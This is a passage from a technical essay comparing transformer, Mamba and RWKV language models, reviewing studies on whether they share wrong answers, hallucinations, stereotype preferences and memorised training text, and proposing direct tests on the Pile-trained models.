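A stricter test is the correlation between the models' log-probabilities after controlling for the three heuristics. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen don't report this correlation, but their published figures put a lower limit on it.

Suppose the heuristics explain the same share, $R^2$, of the variance in two models. Let $r$ be the correlation between the models' log-probabilities, $f$ the correlation between the parts that the heuristics explain, and $\rho$ the correlation between the remainders. If both regressions use the same heuristics, neither remainder correlates with either explained part, and so

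$$r = R^2 f + (1-R^2)\,\rho$$

Because $f$ can't exceed 1, it follows that

$$\rho \ge \frac{r-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

The table applies this to two models that correlate at exactly 0.93.

| Variance explained by the heuristics | Lowest possible correlation between the remainders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 60% | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.30 |
| 93% | 0 |

The same correlation of 0.93 is therefore stronger evidence of similarity later in training. Near the peak, the heuristics explain over 90% of the variance, so two models could correlate at 0.93 merely because both have learned word frequencies. Later the heuristics explain less, and the models could not stay at 0.93 unless they also agreed on much of what the heuristics miss. If the heuristics still explained 80% of the variance in the Parc models at step 4,000, the parts left unexplained would have to correlate at 0.65 or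 more.

This is better evidence of similarity than the raw correlation, but it still doesn't measure shared mistakes. The heuristics ignore the order of all but the last few words, and they distinguish grammatical continuations from ungrammatical ones only when those words are enough to do so. Two competent models will agree about grammar and topic, and that agreement is left in the remainders. So is part of the effect of word frequency, if its relation to the models' log-probabilities isn't linear.

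A stricter version would add a much stronger model's log-probabilities to the regression. These would account for most of what makes a word predictable to any good reader, so what remained would be closer to the small models' own quirks. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen have released the models, test words and code, so neither version would require training new models.

### Does the task itself produce the agreement?

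Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that next-word prediction may be the largest factor behind the phases, "and perhaps the decisive one". The phases appeared both in models trained on the Pile and in models trained on OpenWebText. The regressions also changed little when the word counts came from the other corpus instead of the model's own training corpus. A model trained on the Pile thus seems to learn mostly general statistics of English, which it would also have learned from OpenWebText.

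That is a reasonable guess about why the phases occur, but the study can't confirm it because every model was trained on the same task. The evidence on training data is also limited, because the Mamba and RWKV-4 models were trained only on OpenWebText, so only transformers were compared across corpora. Two models can also pass through the same phases while giving quite different probabilities to a particular word. On their conference poster, Michaelov and colleagues leave open whether language models must follow the path that all of these did.

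The more serious limit is that the Parc models' training stopped early, after less than 1% as much text as the original Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 models saw. Among the Pythia models, the largest moved furthest from the three heuristics late in training, and scores on standard tests mostly rose only after a model had learned five-word sequences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen take this as a sign that the models were by then using more complex cues. If architecture matters anywhere, one would expect it to matter in how models use those cues. On the Parc page at Hugging Face, the developers recommend the original models as a base for further work, since these are likely to perform substantially better.

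### Comparing the fully trained models through human readers

The available comparison of the original models, which were trained on the full Pile, is indirect. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen measured how well each architecture's surprisal (the negative log-probability it gives a word) predicts how people respond to words. They used five sizes of Pythia, five of Mamba and four of RWKV-4.

Six of the 12 datasets that Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen used record the N400, a dip in brain voltage that is deepest about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word. The dip is larger when the word is less predictable. The other six record reading times, from eye-tracking or from tasks in which people press a button or make a choice to bring up each word. For each dataset and model, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the human measure from each word's surprisal and other properties, such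 as its frequency. They compared how well the regressions fitted.

| Human measure | Datasets | People in each | Better fit at similar size | Effect of using a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N400 | 6 | 16 to 50 | Mamba at most sizes, RWKV-4 at half or more | Better fit on four datasets |
| Eye-tracking, passages | 2 | 10 and 84 | Pythia | Worse fit |
| Button-press reading, passages | 2 | 35 and 181 | Pythia at most sizes on the larger dataset, unclear on the other | Worse fit, though only weakly on the smaller dataset |
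| Choosing each next word, passages | 1 | 63 | Pythia at most sizes | Worse fit |
| Button-press reading, specially written sentences | 1 | 216 | Mamba and RWKV-4 at all but one size | Better fit, but weak evidence |

The N400 results favor the recurrent models, but none of the differences between architectures remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Mamba predicted the brain responses better than Pythia at every size on one dataset, at all but one size on three, and at all but two on the remaining two. The best-fitting model on every dataset was recurrent, though each dataset had only 14 models to compare.

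Part of Mamba's advantage comes from predicting text better overall. It has lower perplexity than Pythia at every size, and on most of the N400 datasets, models that predict text better also predict the brain response better. When Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen compared the models by perplexity instead of size, Mamba looked relatively worse on these datasets and RWKV-4 relatively better. They describe the comparison by perplexity as less clear-cut.

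In contrast to the N400 results, larger and better models predicted reading times less well on most of the reading-time datasets, in all three architectures. The exception was the dataset of sentences that researchers had written to vary in how predictable a word was, as they do in N400 experiments. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen think this design is the most likely reason its results are more like the N400 results than like those from ordinary passages.

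Model size had an effect in the same direction for all three architectures on most datasets, with two possible exceptions. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen found that differences between architectures "tend to be dwarfed" by differences among models of the same architecture. For someone choosing a model of human reading, the model's size and quality matter more than whether it uses attention.

An equal fit to human reading times is only weak evidence that the models make the same mistakes. Models that agreed word by word would be expected to fit equally well, but two models can also do so for different reasons. If the surprisals of two models each correlated at 0.5 with reading time, their correlation with each other could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

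A difference in fit is more informative, because two models that agreed on the probability of every word would fit the human data equally well. The clearest difference is in one eye-tracking dataset, where Pythia predicted reading best at every model size. Both recurrent architectures remained significantly worse after adjustment for perplexity and correction for multiple tests.

Capability can't explain this result for RWKV-4. It predicts text less well than Pythia at each size, and worse predictors generally fit the human data better on this dataset, so RWKV-4 should have fit better than Pythia. Memory could explain the result, since the models read the whole preceding passage and not just one sentence, but no architecture differed significantly from the others on the two button-press datasets or the word-choice task, where the models also read whole passages. The eye-tracking data include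 almost 200,000 measurements, but from only ten readers. I would treat the result as a reason to test matched models on long passages, but not yet as evidence that fixed-size memory changes which words a model gets wrong.

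## Do they choose the same wrong answers?

Two models that give nearly the same probabilities to words in ordinary text can still answer a hard question differently, because the choice may depend on a tiny difference between two options. On multiple-choice tests, models from different developers agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by guessing at random. It is much less certain whether a different architecture reduces this agreement. One study that compared a state-space model with transformers found opposite results for base and instruction-tuned models.

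### One state-space model and three transformers

Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion parameters, with three transformers of about the same size. One is Falcon3-7B, from the same model family, developed by the Technology Innovation Institute. The others are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v0.3. The table gives each pair's CAPA, the chance-corrected score that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

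| Pair | What the two share | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | Neither | 0.0167 | 0.0665 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | Neither | 0.0105 | 0.0582 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | Family | 0.0619 | 0.1111 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | Architecture | 0.0422 | 0.1730 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | Architecture | 0.0235 | 0.1584 |

Among the base models, pairs that share neither family nor architecture average 0.014. Sharing a family adds about 0.048, and sharing an architecture adds about 0.019. Among the tuned models, pairs that share neither average 0.062, and sharing an architecture adds more than sharing a family (about 0.103 compared with 0.049).

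Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that using a design such as Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied. The results for base models support this, but the results for tuned models, taken at face value, suggest that architecture matters about twice as much as model family.

Both contrasts use the Falcon3 transformer, so both may partly reflect something peculiar to that model. A cleaner comparison using the same numbers is whether the Falcon3 transformer is more like its relative with a different architecture or more like an unrelated transformer. As a base model, it is more like its relative (0.062, against 0.042 and 0.024 for the unrelated transformers). After tuning, it is more like the unrelated transformers (0.173 and 0.158, against 0.111 for its relative). The direction is the same for Llama and Mistral,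 but the size differs. Among base models, sharing an architecture adds 0.026 in the comparison with Llama and only 0.013 with Mistral.

### Low scores and overconfident models

Low scores like these don't mean that two models rarely choose the same wrong answer, because CAPA depends heavily on confidence. For example, a model might get 30% of ten-option questions right, always give its chosen option a probability of 0.3 and split the rest evenly among the other options. Its CAPA with itself would be only 0.047, less than the score for the two base Falcons. Real models are surer of some answers than of others, which raises the maximum score somewhat, but a base-model score of 0.06 could still represent a good deal of agreement.

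Tuned models tend to be overconfident, so it is risky to compare score differences among base models with those among tuned models. Ratios give a different result. Sharing an architecture multiplies the average score by 2.4 among base models and by 2.7 among tuned models, while sharing a family multiplies it by 4.6 among base models and by 1.8 among tuned models. By this measure, tuning weakened the effect of family but barely changed the effect of architecture.

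Confidence could also explain why the order reverses. If tuning raised confidence less for Falcon3 Mamba than for the transformers, every pair with Falcon3 Mamba would score lower, even if the models' choices were no more different. The tuned results fit this, since all three pairs with Falcon3 Mamba score below both pairs without it.

One could check this by recalculating CAPA from the chosen answers alone, giving each a probability of 1. Goel and colleagues used that version elsewhere in their study but don't report it for the Falcon models. Until someone reports it, the tuned models are weak evidence that architecture changes which wrong answers a model picks.

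### How much do the two Falcons have in common?

The Falcon comparison would be much stronger if the two models had been trained on the same text, but the developer's documents don't show that they were.

| | Falcon3 Mamba | Falcon3 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 7.3 trillion tokens | 14 trillion tokens |
| Languages | Mainly English | English, French, Spanish and Portuguese |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | About 65,000 | About 131,000 |
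| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, base model | About 30% | 39% |
| Accuracy on the same leaderboard's questions, tuned model | 34% | 41% |

The Technology Innovation Institute made Falcon3 Mamba by training an older model, Falcon Mamba, on a further 1.5 trillion tokens, according to its model page, *Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Base* (2024). Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues report in *Falcon Mamba* (2024) that they trained the older model on 5.8 trillion tokens, mostly the data used for the earlier Falcon2 transformer with non-English text removed.

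The transformer was trained differently, on 14 trillion tokens in four languages, according to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-7B-Base* (2024). Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024), an overview of the family, describes a single large training run and doesn't say that Falcon3 Mamba used the same text. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*, a page about the tuned transformer, lists the model's training data as not publicly available. The two corpora probably overlap, since the institute assembled both from web pages, code and scientific text, but nobody outside the institute can say by how much.

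The contrast for family therefore combines the effects of any documents the two models share, the developer's methods of filtering text and perhaps its choice of tuning data. It will understate the effect of a fully shared corpus if the two Falcons' documents overlap only partly, or if Llama and Mistral trained on many of the same web pages.

The two Falcon3 models may have been tuned on the same data, which would make the reversal harder to explain. According to the developer's page, Falcon3 Mamba was post-trained on 1.2 million samples, and NVIDIA gives the same number for the Falcon3 transformer. Goel and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be why the tuned transformers are so similar. Yet the two Falcons, which also share a developer, agree less with each other than the Falcon3 transformer does with Llama and Mistral.

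The Mamba model is also not strictly a "base" model, because Zuo and colleagues included some instruction data in the final stage of its pretraining.

The two Falcon3 models also differ in accuracy. Goel and colleagues chose versions of Llama and Mistral whose accuracy was within five percentage points of Falcon3 Mamba's, but they did not apply this limit to the Falcon3 transformer. According to the developer's figures, the transformer's base version scores about nine points higher than Mamba's on MMLU-Pro, a set of some 12,000 questions, most with ten options. (The page for Falcon3 Mamba gives a rescaled score of 22.6, which corresponds to about 30% correct.) A gap in accuracy limits how similar two models can be, so the family effect among the base models would probably be larger if the two Falcons were equally accurate.

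The comparison also lacks a seed baseline, so nobody knows what score two separately trained copies of the Falcon3 transformer would reach. The rest of the family can't provide one because those models weren't trained independently. According to Hugging Face's overview, the developer made the 10-billion-parameter version by duplicating layers of the 7-billion one and training further. It made the two smallest versions by pruning and distillation, or cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it. Goel and colleagues also don't report a score for Llama with Mistral, which would have shown whether unrelated transformers are generally as similar as these results imply.

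### A survey of 349 models

Kim and colleagues studied far more models, though almost all were transformers. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices. All 60,726 pairs of models agreed more often than random choices would. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard where the questions have four options, the average for 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices.

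Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the pairs of models to find out which agree most. When two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures both get a Hugging Face question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer adds 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. This might suggest that architecture matters at least as much as the developer's data.

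The architecture coefficient in Kim and colleagues' regression doesn't show whether state-space models and transformers make the same mistakes, because "architecture" there means the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Nearly all these classes are transformers with small differences in design. Falcon3 Mamba is the only state-space model among the 349 models, so only 348 of the 60,726 pairs compare a state-space model with a transformer. Without it, the coefficient would have been almost the same.

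Models with the same class often share an origin. More than 40 of the 349 models have the same 14.77 billion parameters as Qwen2.5-14B and load with the same class. Their names suggest that many are retrained copies or mergers of Qwen models. The regression attributes some of the agreement among these related models to architecture.

A model's class can also be misleading about its origin. Falcon3-7B, Yi-1.5 and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model come from three different companies, but all count as Llama models. One version of InternLM2.5-20B has its own class, while another, which a user converted to the Llama format, counts as a Llama model. Converting a file changes the label but not how the model carries information forward.

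Even if every model's architecture were labelled correctly, hidden connections between models would remain. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, compared with 97% for two Llama models, one of which is built on the other. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. A regression that uses only company names to identify related models must treat these two as unrelated.

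The published coefficients are also less certain than they appear. The standard error for sharing a class is 0.001, but each model is in 348 pairs and many models are close relatives, so the 60,726 pairs are far from independent. A more useful analysis of the same data would distinguish pairs descended from the same trained network from pairs that only share a class. If Falcon3-7B agreed with Llama no more than with an equally accurate Gemma model, sharing a class would have little effect beyond that of shared descent.

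The HELM data include three versions of Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, with accuracies from 66% to 78%. Kim and colleagues left architecture out of their HELM regression because they had no consistent information on it, but they have released the models' answers. Anyone could use these to compare Jamba's wrong answers with those of equally accurate transformers. However, Jamba's developer, AI21, also used its own data, so any differences might not be due to architecture.

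### Better models agree more

In these studies, accuracy influences agreement more clearly than architecture does. The next table uses Kim and colleagues' regressions to predict how often two models from different companies give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below that leaderboard's average accuracy.

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face, different classes | HELM |
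|---|---|---|
| Both high | 45% | 74% |
| Both average | 40% | 60% |
| Both low | 39% | 52% |
| One high, one low | 38% | 58% |

On HELM, agreement rises steeply as both models improve. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two weak models agree slightly more than a strong model and a weak one, so similar accuracy seems to matter there as well as high accuracy. The Hugging Face models also span a narrower range of accuracies, because Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on that leaderboard.

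Goel and colleagues found the same upward trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most tasks from a second test, BIG-Bench Hard. The trend was steeper for tuned models than for base models. It also appeared when they used only the chosen answers and when they used error consistency, so the models' confidence can't fully explain it.

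A model can share more wrong answers with others simply because it is better at ruling out implausible ones. Two models that guess at random among the nine wrong options of a ten-option question will agree 11% of the time. If both rule out the same seven and guess between the remaining two, they will agree 50% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may choose those more often.

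Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions, and two models make independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. If each model answers half the questions correctly, both were actually correct on about 5% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each answers 90% correctly, the figure is 72%.

Question difficulty seems to explain little of the trend. Goel and colleagues measured how hard each question was by how many models missed it, and found similar CAPA scores at every difficulty level except for a slight rise on the hardest questions. Wrong answer keys could partly explain that rise, since a question with a wrong key will look very hard. Repeating the comparison on questions whose answers people have rechecked would help.

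The link with accuracy makes the capability problem worse. If a new architecture also made models more accurate, they could agree more with existing models even if the design itself made their mistakes less alike. A weaker model might seem usefully different only because it makes cruder mistakes.

Shared wrong answers cause problems when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was larger for models from the same developer or class as the judge. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine models marked the written answers of 39 others. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model being marked ranged from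 0.35 to 0.65. All nine judges were transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a recurrent judge would be less biased.

### A direct comparison of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV

Neither study compares the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the Pile. Goel and colleagues included five sizes of Pythia but no Mamba or RWKV model trained on that corpus, and Kim and colleagues included none of the three. The models are public, so the comparison could be made without training new ones.

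Running Pythia-2.8B, Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-3B on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, would be a good first test. There are thousands of possible wrong words, so two models are unlikely to give the same one by chance. MMLU-Pro would probably be too hard for models of this size. One would run each model on every passage in 32-bit precision and save the word it rates most likely, then report how often each pair of models is wrong on the same passage and how often they give the same wrong word.

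The test has roughly 5,000 passages, which is enough to measure how often Pythia and Mamba choose the same wrong word. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia misses 35.3% of the passages and Mamba misses 30.8%. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss about 540 of the same passages, or 10.9% of the test. If Pythia missed every passage that Mamba misses, they would have about 1,540 misses in common. Even 540 shared misses would be enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about four percentage points either way.

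The rate needs reference points, because some passages strongly suggest one wrong word that any competent model may choose. Comparing Pythia with a transformer that has about the same accuracy on LAMBADA but was trained on a different corpus would show how often that happens. Pythia and its deduplicated version have the same architecture and learned from nearly the same documents in a different order, so their agreement could roughly substitute for a seed baseline. If Pythia agreed with Mamba almost as often as with its own deduplicated version, architecture would have little effect on these mistakes. If it agreed with Mamba no more often than with the transformer trained on other text, sharing the Pile would not be enough to make models with different architectures choose the same wrong words.

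More accurate models tend to agree more, so a test should also compare Pythia-2.8B with Mamba-1.4B, which is smaller but about as accurate. If a result held for both this pair and a pair matched in size, differences in accuracy or size could not easily explain it.

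## Do they share false statements, stereotypes and memorised text?

On a multiple-choice test, a model can only choose from the wrong answers it is given. When it writes freely, it can also invent facts, contradict a text in its prompt, favour stereotypes or recite passages from its training data. A few studies of these failures compare architectures trained on the same corpus, but they report only how often each model fails, not whether the models fail on the same cases.

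### False statements

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest comparison, covering transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on 20 tests of hallucination (false or unsupported output). It distinguishes factuality, whether an answer is true, from faithfulness, whether it follows the text or instructions in the prompt. Every architecture hallucinated, and transformers did so neither more nor less often overall than the other designs.

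The models scored differently on two tests, PopQA and MemoTrap. PopQA asks for little-known facts. MemoTrap asks a model to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as finishing "Actions speak louder than" with "pictures". The model fails if it gives the memorised ending instead. In the table, higher scores are better and the transformer's score is listed second.

| Recurrent or hybrid model | Transformer | PopQA | MemoTrap |
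|---|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba-7B | Falcon-7B | 0.7 and 17.5 | 58.8 and 38.9 |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | Gemma2-2B | 7.6 and 14.6 | 54.7 and 42.7 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | Gemma2-9B | 16.0 and 21.3 | 42.4 and 34.4 |
| Jamba | Mixtral-8x7B | 0.4 and 31.9 | 69.3 and 36.1 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent layers store fewer rare facts and make a model rely more on its prompt. But these pairs differ in training as well as architecture, and some of the scores look odd. FalconMamba scores near zero on PopQA, yet it beats Falcon-7B by 64.1 to 58.7 on TriviaQA, another test of factual recall. PopQA counts only exact matches, so some of FalconMamba's answers may be correct but score zero because of their wording.

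The MemoTrap gap might also be due entirely to the instruction data in FalconMamba's pretraining rather than to its architecture. Instruction tuning alone raises Falcon-7B's score from 38.9 to 60.8, slightly above FalconMamba's.

Comparing Pythia and Mamba is a fairer test because both were trained on the Pile, and it reverses both results. The next table also includes SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about a passage in the prompt. Pythia's score comes first.

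| Size | PopQA | MemoTrap | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130–160 million | 0.0 and 1.9 | 72.4 and 71.6 | 6.1 and 1.4 |
| 370–410 million | 1.6 and 1.6 | 64.1 and 59.9 | 9.1 and 5.5 |
| 790 million–1 billion | 2.5 and 7.5 | 54.4 and 50.0 | 11.4 and 7.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 4.7 and 8.5 | 56.6 and 47.5 | 13.2 and 9.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 6.0 and 11.9 | 51.0 and 47.3 | 20.0 and 13.8 |

Here the state-space model recalls more rare facts, and the transformer follows the prompt better. Huang and colleagues think the usual pattern may not emerge in models trained on only 300 billion tokens. As evidence, they write that Pythia, Mamba and Finch (a later RWKV model) improve with size on MemoTrap, but the scores they report mostly fall as the models grow. Pythia's score drops from 72.4 at 160 million parameters to 42.4 at 12 billion.

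Finch, a later version of RWKV, can't replace RWKV-4 in this comparison. *Training Data Memorization & Performance for Large Language Model Architectures* (McGrath, 2024), a University of Edinburgh master's thesis, notes that the RWKV developers stopped using the Pile after version 4.

Mamba's lead on facts may just reflect its lower loss. Most of that lead disappears when Mamba-1.4B is compared with Pythia-2.8B, which predicts the Pile about equally well. Their averages over the factuality tests are 25.2 and 25.8. Mamba still leads on PopQA, by 8.5 to 6.0, but trails slightly on TriviaQA. The gap on SQuAD grows, with Mamba scoring 9.0 and Pythia 20.0. The two models differ in size, but the results suggest that any effect of architecture is more likely to be on how models use a passage than on which facts they have learned.

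More training can also shrink a gap in knowledge. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA models trained on the same data at each stage. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2, a revised version of Mamba, scored 17 points below the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. With 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was 1.37 points. This suggests that recurrent layers are not simply bad at storing facts.

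### Replacing attention inside one model

Huang and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they replaced 25% or 50% of the attention layers in Llama 3 8B, a transformer, with Mamba layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers without changing the architecture. They then trained the new layers on the same text and tuned all the models on the same instructions. The table gives average scores before and after that tuning.

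| New layers | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| 25% attention | 31.4, then 35.7 | 43.2, then 44.0 |
| 25% Mamba | 35.7, then 35.9 | 42.9, then 42.5 |
| 50% attention | 30.3, then 34.8 | 39.0, then 40.6 |
| 50% Mamba | 34.3, then 34.5 | 39.1, then 39.6 |

Before tuning, the models with Mamba layers were about four points more faithful than the attention models and almost equally factual. Huang and colleagues emphasise that tuning helped the attention models much more, but it left the two designs within half a point of each other on faithfulness. The early advantage might not come from the architecture. If the Mamba layers inherited any weights from the attention layers they replaced, they had a head start over layers that began from scratch.

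None of this shows whether the models make the same false statements. On PopQA, Pythia-2.8B answers 6.0% of questions correctly and Mamba-2.8B 11.9%, so both must be wrong on at least 82% of them, whatever their architectures. It would be more useful to compare their wrong answers. If both give the same wrong birthplace for an obscure painter, they may have learned it from the same document or guessed the same likely city. The saved answers would show how often their wrong answers match, and a transformer trained on other text could serve as the control, as in the proposed LAMBADA test.

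### Stereotyped preferences

Stereotype tests usually compare the probabilities a model gives to alternative sentences. CrowS-Pairs has about 1,500 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. A pair in this style would be "My grandmother can't use a computer" and "My niece can't use a computer". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

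StereoSet adds an option that makes no sense, so that it can score language ability separately from the preference for stereotypes. For "My grandmother is ... with computers", a model might choose among "hopeless", "brilliant" and "purple", and a model that often picks "purple" is bad at language. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic thanked the receptionist because she had booked the appointment", "she" is the receptionist. A biased model does better on sentences like this than on the same sentences with "he" instead.

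The matched comparisons discussed so far don't include any of these tests. The six tests that Gu and Dao used for Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 measure word prediction and reasoning, and the 20 tests in Huang and colleagues' study measure hallucination. They therefore provide neither average stereotype scores at equal size nor any measure of whether the models favour the same stereotypes. (The pronoun-swap experiment on Pythia varies the training data and keeps the architecture fixed.)

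The Parc models could disagree on stereotypes even though their log-probabilities for ordinary words correlated at 0.93 or more. A stereotype score depends on the difference in log-probability between two nearly identical sentences. Subtracting cancels most of what makes a sentence predictable, such as its grammar and topic, so two models could agree closely on each sentence and still prefer different ones.

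The models could also agree because of word frequencies rather than stereotypes. In the example above, part of the difference comes from how often "grandmother" and "niece" follow "My", before computers are mentioned. All three architectures learn word frequencies early in training, so they will probably share this part of the preference even if they have learned different stereotypes. A comparison could remove it by scoring only the words after the one that changes.

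Error consistency would show whether two models favour the stereotyped sentence in the same pairs, if one counted each such preference as an error.

### Reciting the training data

Memorised text seems to offer the most direct link between a model's output and its corpus. Researchers test for it with extraction from a prefix, in which they give the model the beginning of a training passage and let it repeatedly generate the most likely next token. They count the passage as memorised if the output matches the original for long enough, usually 50 tokens.

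Recurrent models could memorise training text long before Mamba was introduced. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) compared small networks of several designs, each with about 620,000 parameters, and found that all memorised a secret planted in their training text.

In a thesis that has not been peer reviewed, McGrath compared the newer architectures on the Pile, using 150 tokens of each sample as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Each baseline run used 10,000 samples, and McGrath ran every model at least five times.

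| Model | Corpus | Exact match | Near match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | The Pile | 2.26% | 1.31% |
| Pythia-2.8B | The Pile | 1.81% | 1.23% |
| Mamba-2.8B | SlimPajama | 1.07% | 0.62% |
| BTLM-3B, a transformer | SlimPajama | 0.80% | 0.58% |

Mamba reproduced about a quarter more passages word for word than Pythia did. If the samples were independent, the gap of 0.45 percentage points would be just over twice its standard error in a single run. Repeated runs should make the gap more certain, although McGrath found the results varied widely from run to run. The second pair of models, trained on a cleaned web corpus, SlimPajama, shows a gap in the same direction.

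Lower loss could well explain this. Reciting 50 tokens requires 50 correct predictions in a row, so small improvements in accuracy compound. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, independently, it will complete the passage 61% of the time. At 99.5%, it will do so 78% of the time. McGrath compares models by size without adjusting for loss, but the results are in the order one would expect if loss were the cause. RWKV-4 predicts the Pile less well than Pythia and also recites much less of it. McGrath attributes RWKV-4's low rate to information fading over long sequences, which is also possible. Comparing Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-2.8B on the same passages would help to separate the two explanations.

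McGrath's other evidence comes from membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. One method, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, on the theory that unseen text contains more tokens with very low probabilities. Most of these methods identified training texts more easily with Mamba than with Pythia.

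That result is weaker than the extraction result because of the test set, WikiMIA. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) explains that WikiMIA's "seen" texts come from web pages created before 2017 and its "unseen" texts from pages created after 2023. A model may predict the newer pages less accurately because they describe newer events. A model that predicts text better could show a larger difference between the two groups without having memorised anything.

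*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this flaw by stopping a Pythia model partway through training and comparing documents it had already processed with documents it had not yet reached. Min-K% and a refined version scored between 0.489 and 0.502 on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, where guessing would score 0.5. McGrath used the same two methods, so those results probably reflect the date of the text more than memorisation.

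### Do they recite the same passages?

McGrath found that both Mamba and Pythia memorised more from GitHub, the Pile's computer code, than from its other sources. This is only weak evidence that they memorised the same passages, because models can memorise the same kind of text without memorising any of the same documents. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied six families of transformers trained on different corpora. Code and other highly structured text made up the largest share of what most of the models recited, even though their overall rates differed by a factor of up to 100.

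The thesis doesn't report how many passages Mamba and Pythia both recited, but the rates it gives for each model suggest a rough range. They would share about four in every 10,000 passages if they had memorised them independently, and 181 if Mamba had memorised everything Pythia did. The true figure is probably well above four, because text that appears many times in a corpus is easier for any model to memorise.

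Language models that share the transformer architecture but differ in size can memorise much of the same text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorised all but 1,426 of the 12,148 sequences that a related model with 2.7 billion parameters had memorised, an overlap of 88%. It had also memorised 94% of the sequences that a model with 125 million parameters had memorised.

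Chance also affects which passages a model reproduces. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed memorised sequences from the training data and retrained the model, which could still complete some of them word for word, perhaps because similar text remained. Repeating the training on the same filtered data produced about the same number of these completions, but many were of different sequences. Such completions are probably less stable across runs than those of text that a corpus repeats hundreds of times, but they show why a comparison between architectures needs a seed baseline. They also show that reproducing a passage doesn't prove that the model was trained on that exact passage.

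A more recent study, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), found no overlap in the text memorised by models from different families, even though all were transformers. The researchers trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models further on the same million web examples. Within the Pythia family, a 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised 96% of the text that a 1-billion-parameter model had memorised. Borkar and colleagues attribute the lack of overlap between families to differences in how each family processes text, including its tokenizer.

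An overlap of zero is suspiciously low. The larger OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models memorised 8.90% and 3.45% of the examples, so if each had memorised a random set, they would have had about 3,000 in common. Both families also memorised simple, repetitive text more readily, which should have increased the overlap. A difference in the kinds of text they memorise seems unlikely to have eliminated it. A likelier explanation is that the tokenizers split the text differently, so the first 50 tokens of an example ended at a different word for each family and the study counted the same passage as different ones. Borkar and colleagues don't report such a problem, but I would want to rule it out before drawing conclusions about architecture.

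Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 avoid this difficulty because they share a tokenizer. One could group passages by how many copies the Pile contains, give all three models the same 150-token prompts, and count the passages that both models in each pair reproduce. If Mamba and Pythia overlapped far more than chance among passages with the same number of copies, repetition alone could not explain the overlap.

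## Which failures follow from the way each architecture stores its context?

Any recurrent model stores what it reads in a state of fixed size, so some prompts are too long for it to repeat exactly, whatever text it was trained on. To recite a passage from its training data, a model instead draws on its parameters, which all three architectures have.

### How much can a fixed state hold?

A state of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible values. If two prompts leave a model in the same state, its most likely continuation is the same for both, so it can't copy both correctly. There are $V^L$ strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, and a model that copies all of them needs a different state for each one. This requires

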